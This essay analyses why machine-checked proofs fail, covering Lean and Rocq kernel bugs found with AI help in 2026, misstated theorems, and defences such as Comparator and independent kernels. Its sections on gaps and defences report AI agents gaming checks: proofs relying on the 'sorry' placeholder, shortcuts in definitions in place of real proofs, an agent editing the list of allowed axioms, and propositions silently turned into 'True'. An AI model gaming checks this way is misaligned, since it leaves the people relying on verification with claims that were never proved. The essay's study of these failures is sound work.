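Milawa comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The official checkers of Lean and Rocq have no such proof, and in 2026 people using AI systems found many mistakes in both. Each recorded failure of a machine-checked proof violates at least one of the four conditions of a certificate: the logic is sound, the checker implements it, the formal statement expresses what its author meant, and the formal model matches the running system. A stronger or weaker logic would have prevented very few of these failures.

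### Contradictions in the logic itself

Martin-Löf's first type theory broke condition 1 because its type of all types led to Girard's paradox. A weaker system with a hierarchy of universes avoids the contradiction. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) mentions program verifiers from the 1980s whose axioms about sets were either inconsistent or false in any theory with an empty set. Those axioms were wrong rather than too strong. Faulty rules for definitions, like those in early versions of HOL and in Isabelle, can make even a very weak logic inconsistent.

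### Bugs in the kernel

In Lean and Rocq, False is a proposition that should have no proof, because everything follows from it. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for such proofs and found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Rocq with its usual optional axioms is as strong as Lean, so the strength of the logics doesn't explain the difference. Finding none in Lean was weak evidence that its kernel had no bugs that would allow a proof of False.

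On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

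Three days later, Ramana Kumar, a co-author of Candle, published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture, open for nearly a century, is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. Kumar produced the proof with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

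The proof was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. In their postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they trace the failure to two unrelated mistakes. The kernel lacked a check in its handling of nested inductive types, such as trees whose branches are stored in a list. Nanoda had that check, but the copy used was a week old and lacked a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and a corrected version was already available.

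Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models capable of finding them had become available.

The developers call this an implementation bug, not "a hole in Lean's meta-theory". That seems right, because a version of Lean with a single universe, though much weaker, would have had the same bug if its kernel handled nested types the same way.

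The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve repairs and precautions. They cover the two July bugs, three other soundness bugs and one possible one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, describes three more ways to prove False, bringing the total to eight confirmed soundness bugs in less than eight weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models, reported all three.

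| Date of release | Fault | Did other checks still work? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on variables | Comparator did |
| 28 July | Missing check on nested inductive types | Comparator did not; current versions of nanoda did |
| 10 August | Three further bugs | Comparator was open to one of them unless the user added a second kernel |
| 14 September | Stored results of comparisons depended on the order of earlier ones | Nanoda did |
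| 14 September | Faulty test for whether a type is a proposition | Nanoda did not; Lean4Lean probably did |
| 14 September | Overflowing counter in the software that runs Lean programs | Kernels that don't use this software did |

All three September bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they do not threaten mathematicians who check their own proofs. But they matter to anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or from an AI system trained to get proofs past the checker.

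Four of the twelve August changes concern inductive types, which are also the part of Lean's logic that Lean4Lean has yet to specify. The bugs came from the complicated code that handles these types, not from the strength they add to Lean's logic. Metamath's short checkers for ZFC contain no such code.

### Faults underneath the kernel

Bugs in the software a kernel depends on can cause errors in the kernel itself. The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for compiled Lean programs and for the official kernel. Lean's developers also stopped supporting old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in those versions could in rare cases make Lean accept a false statement.

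Mistakes in the runtime can also break condition 4. In slides, the developers of Lean describe how a general-purpose AI system converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. In April, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a buffer overflow, a common type of memory error, in the runtime beneath a verified version of zlib. The proof was still correct, but it was about a mathematical function, and the model did not include the runtime. A stronger logic would not have helped, because nobody had stated a theorem about the runtime's memory.

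While using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method, the security firm Trail of Bits found a related fault, which became public in September. To save time, a Lean user can have compiled code do a calculation that the kernel would otherwise carry out step by step. Lean then adds to the theorem the axiom that, in effect, the compiled code gave the right answer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for cutting up text whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input. This made it possible to derive a contradiction, which the firm used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas Anthropic's formal proof has 13 million.

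The kernel correctly derived a contradiction from a false axiom, so the failure belongs under condition 1 as well as condition 4. It is also the only 2026 case here where a weaker logic would have helped, since Lean without the extra axiom was safe. But the axiom was never meant to make Lean stronger. Lean could in principle prove the same fact by a slower calculation, unless the compiled code is wrong, in which case the axiom is false. Lean also lists the extra axiom when a user asks which axioms the fake proof depends on. The developers fixed the memory problem in about three hours and the disagreement in five days.

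### Misstated theorems and hidden assumptions

A correct proof of the wrong statement breaks condition 3, and such mistakes are much more common than kernel bugs. On 2 October 2026, the FormalConjectures repository contained 3,604 formal statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to misstated ones. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives these figures and reports a similar experience with 50 theorems, whose formal statements were written by hand and reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found errors in 11 of the 50 statements. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

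Some misstated theorems are true only because they apply to nothing. For example, any statement that begins "for every even prime number above 2" is true because no such number exists. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which presents a formal proof in geometry, identifies two ways this can happen. The definitions may describe objects that can't exist, or the theorem may assume results from the literature that are false as formalized. The project reduced the second risk by proving the assumed results in Lean one by one, and its members also checked the main statements by hand.

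Other proofs contain gaps. A Lean user can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on this placeholder. All 44 came from one AI model on one benchmark, so the proportion is weak evidence about AI proofs in general. The paper also cites a group of AI agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

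Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses includes `sorry`, because Lean treats it as an axiom that supplies whatever is missing. *AXLE* (2026) describes an online service that rejects any proof that uses axioms beyond Lean's standard three. But the list doesn't reveal a shortcut in a definition, which changes what the theorem claims without adding an axiom, or an unproved claim that someone has added to the theorem as a hypothesis.

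*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that had turned one unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis. The axiom check could no longer detect the premise, so other checks and a mathematical review had to cover it. An AI agent also once changed the list of axioms that the check allowed. Another audit detected the change 14 minutes later, and the developers restored the list and proved the missing lemma.

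The largest count comes from a project to translate CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), the first full audit found that 1,091 propositions had become "True", which can be proved in one step. The project still appeared to build successfully because its top-level file imported none of the translated files, so Lean never checked them. The team restored the propositions before continuing.

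All these mistakes are possible in any logic. A user of either PRA or ZFC∞ can prove "True", leave out a condition, or assume the conclusion.

### Who checks the statement?

In August, OpenAI released Lean proofs of several research results. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that a person would have to read 0.263% of the code, or about 56 kilobytes, to know what the theorems claim.

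That part is short but can be difficult. The 38 theorem statements relied on 218 definitions written for them, including one project's own version of the complexity class NP. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the relevant fields had checked whether the statements were right. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) adds that the company's model produced the arguments, people wrote the papers with its help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. A reader therefore also has to check that the paper and the Lean code make the same claim.

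AI models can help with this, but their record is mixed. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that an AI system tried to prove three false statements and did not notice they were false in several rounds of review. It kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger changes to them until a person found counterexamples. The project now rechecks a statement when a gap in its proof won't close.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge whether formal statements matched their originals in ordinary language. In ten cases, it accepted one model's version of a statement and rejected another's. Lean proved the two versions equivalent in nine of them, and in one case the texts were identical but received scores of 10 and 2. The newer models in the *Annals* project did better and found mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but the project's creators still confirmed each finding themselves.

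### What each defence presupposes

The LCF architecture allows only the kernel to create theorems. This protects users against mistakes in the rest of the prover if the kernel is correct and no other code can bypass it. The second assumption is doubtful in Lean, because a proof file can contain programs that run alongside the kernel. Candle comes with a proof that user code can't forge theorems.

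Under the de Bruijn criterion, a separate program checks the complete proof. It no longer matters how the original prover was built or whether someone tampered with it, but the checker must be correct, and the user must keep it up to date. An outdated copy of nanoda accepted the Collatz proof.

Several independent kernels give more protection if their developers make different mistakes. Anyone can submit a kernel to Lean's Kernel Arena website, where disagreements between kernels reveal bugs. The four kernels named in Lean's slides (the official one, nanoda, Lean4Lean and nanobruijn) are not fully independent. Lean4Lean's code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the bugs that Selsam reported. The developers could also share a misunderstanding, since nobody has finished a precise description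 of Lean's rules.

Comparator guards against dishonest proofs. The user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem, and Comparator runs the untrusted proof in an isolated sandbox. It then exports the result, confirms that the statement and axioms are as expected, and has a kernel check the proof again. This procedure depends on the sandbox, the kernel, and the user having stated the right theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the Collatz bug worked even through Comparator, which shows the importance of the kernel.

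Because such thorough checking takes time, the AXLE service skips the second kernel check and assumes that every theorem in the file went through the kernel in the normal way. Its developers say this is rarely a problem with AI-generated proofs, but the service offers no protection against a proof designed to get around the kernel.

A verified checker removes most of the risk of kernel bugs, if one trusts the prover that verified it. It is the only defence limited by the strength of the logic. Candle checks proofs in HOL, but no method can translate every Lean proof into HOL, because Lean can prove that HOL is consistent, and HOL, if consistent, cannot. Lean therefore needs its own verified checker, and Lean4Lean, which is meant to be one, is not finished.

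### Larger kernels or smaller ones?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more kernel bugs. "This is going to keep happening", he wrote in a remark quoted by Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, adding that AI systems are very good at exploiting them. He and his colleagues want to strengthen the official kernel, test it more, and encourage people to write other kernels. The September release makes the kernel check some of the rules it generates, as a precaution against mistakes elsewhere in its code. The developers also argue in their postmortem that the Collatz case supports using several kernels, since the fake proof needed two different bugs.

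In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, Isabelle's creator, Paulson, asks why a kernel should do so much. He acknowledges that Isabelle and many other provers have had soundness bugs, and that someone might find a terrible new one tomorrow. Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light build inductive types outside the kernel, from simpler definitions. A mistake in the code that builds them normally leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem, because the kernel checks every step.

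Lean and Rocq have larger kernels partly because they store complete proofs, which could become much longer if every use of an inductive type had to go back to simpler definitions. Their kernels also have to run programs that appear inside types. Lean's developers are nevertheless trying something similar to the HOL approach as an additional check. A new tool, lean-inductive-models, translates inductive types into simpler constructions, and it caught both known false proofs based on the first September bug in the table.

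Kumar's approach is to prove the checker correct, and his company uses Candle. The Collatz case partly supports him, because proving Lean's kernel correct would have exposed the missing check. But it would not have exposed a misstated theorem, and the verified checkers so far cover simpler logics or leave out parts of the prover's actual logic.

Two specialists have publicly bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator, attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and take at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The flaw could be in the statement or in Lean itself. The specialist who predicts this argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI models on Lean proofs, and that models trained this way tend to cheat.

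His opponent, who writes programs that inspect and manipulate Lean code, also expects more bugs and more cheating. But he thinks experts would expose a fake proof quickly, because it has to get past every tool they use to examine it. In the Collatz case, writing out the faulty definition as ordinary source code made Lean report an error. This argument works well for a short proof, but less well for one with millions of lines, where experts first have to find the suspicious part. The bet doesn't settle whether anyone would examine a proof so closely if it claimed nothing surprising.

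### Does automation only move the need for trust?

DeMillo and Lipton think these defences miss the point. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. Their new paper is a response to OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 of 722 manuscripts, which claimed to solve or partly solve 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton make three objections:

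- Someone still has to check the definitions, and a model that misunderstands a problem can produce a perfect proof of something else.
- A checker is also software, so trusting it means trusting its compiler, its operating system and the people who wrote them. Automation hides the need for trust without removing it.
- A proof that nobody can read tells a mathematician only that the result is true, and offers no ideas to use elsewhere.

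The record of misstated theorems supports the first objection well, although the part that people have to read is small. The second is right that some trust always remains, but it exaggerates how much. Readers need to trust only the checker, and not, as DeMillo and Lipton say, the language model that found the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. The postmortem on nanoda's failure found two different bugs, whereas DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that nanoda shared with Lean's kernel. They also mention that OpenAI withdrew and revised several manuscripts because of errors, but this counts against Lean only if those manuscripts were among the 162 it had checked.

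They also warn, correctly, that one false lemma in a shared library would make everything provable. But developers can fix the kernel and recheck the whole library, and only the proofs that depended on the bug would fail.

The third objection is stronger in mathematics than in software. Someone who runs a verified compiler mainly wants to know that it works, while a mathematician usually also wants to know why a theorem is true.

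De Moura thinks people now distrust AI proofs less because of logic than because of ethical objections, such as accusations that AI companies waste water and steal data. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow has hundreds of thousands of lines. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. But mathematicians are still debating whether it answers the original question, and that debate is about condition 3 rather than ethics.

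A larger case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the nonprofit that develops Lean checked the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 statement, so condition 1 requires only that ZFC∞ be consistent. Mathematicians can read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but no one can read the whole proof, so they have to rely on kernels to check it. A bug in Lean's official kernel could mislead them unless a different kernel also checks the proof.
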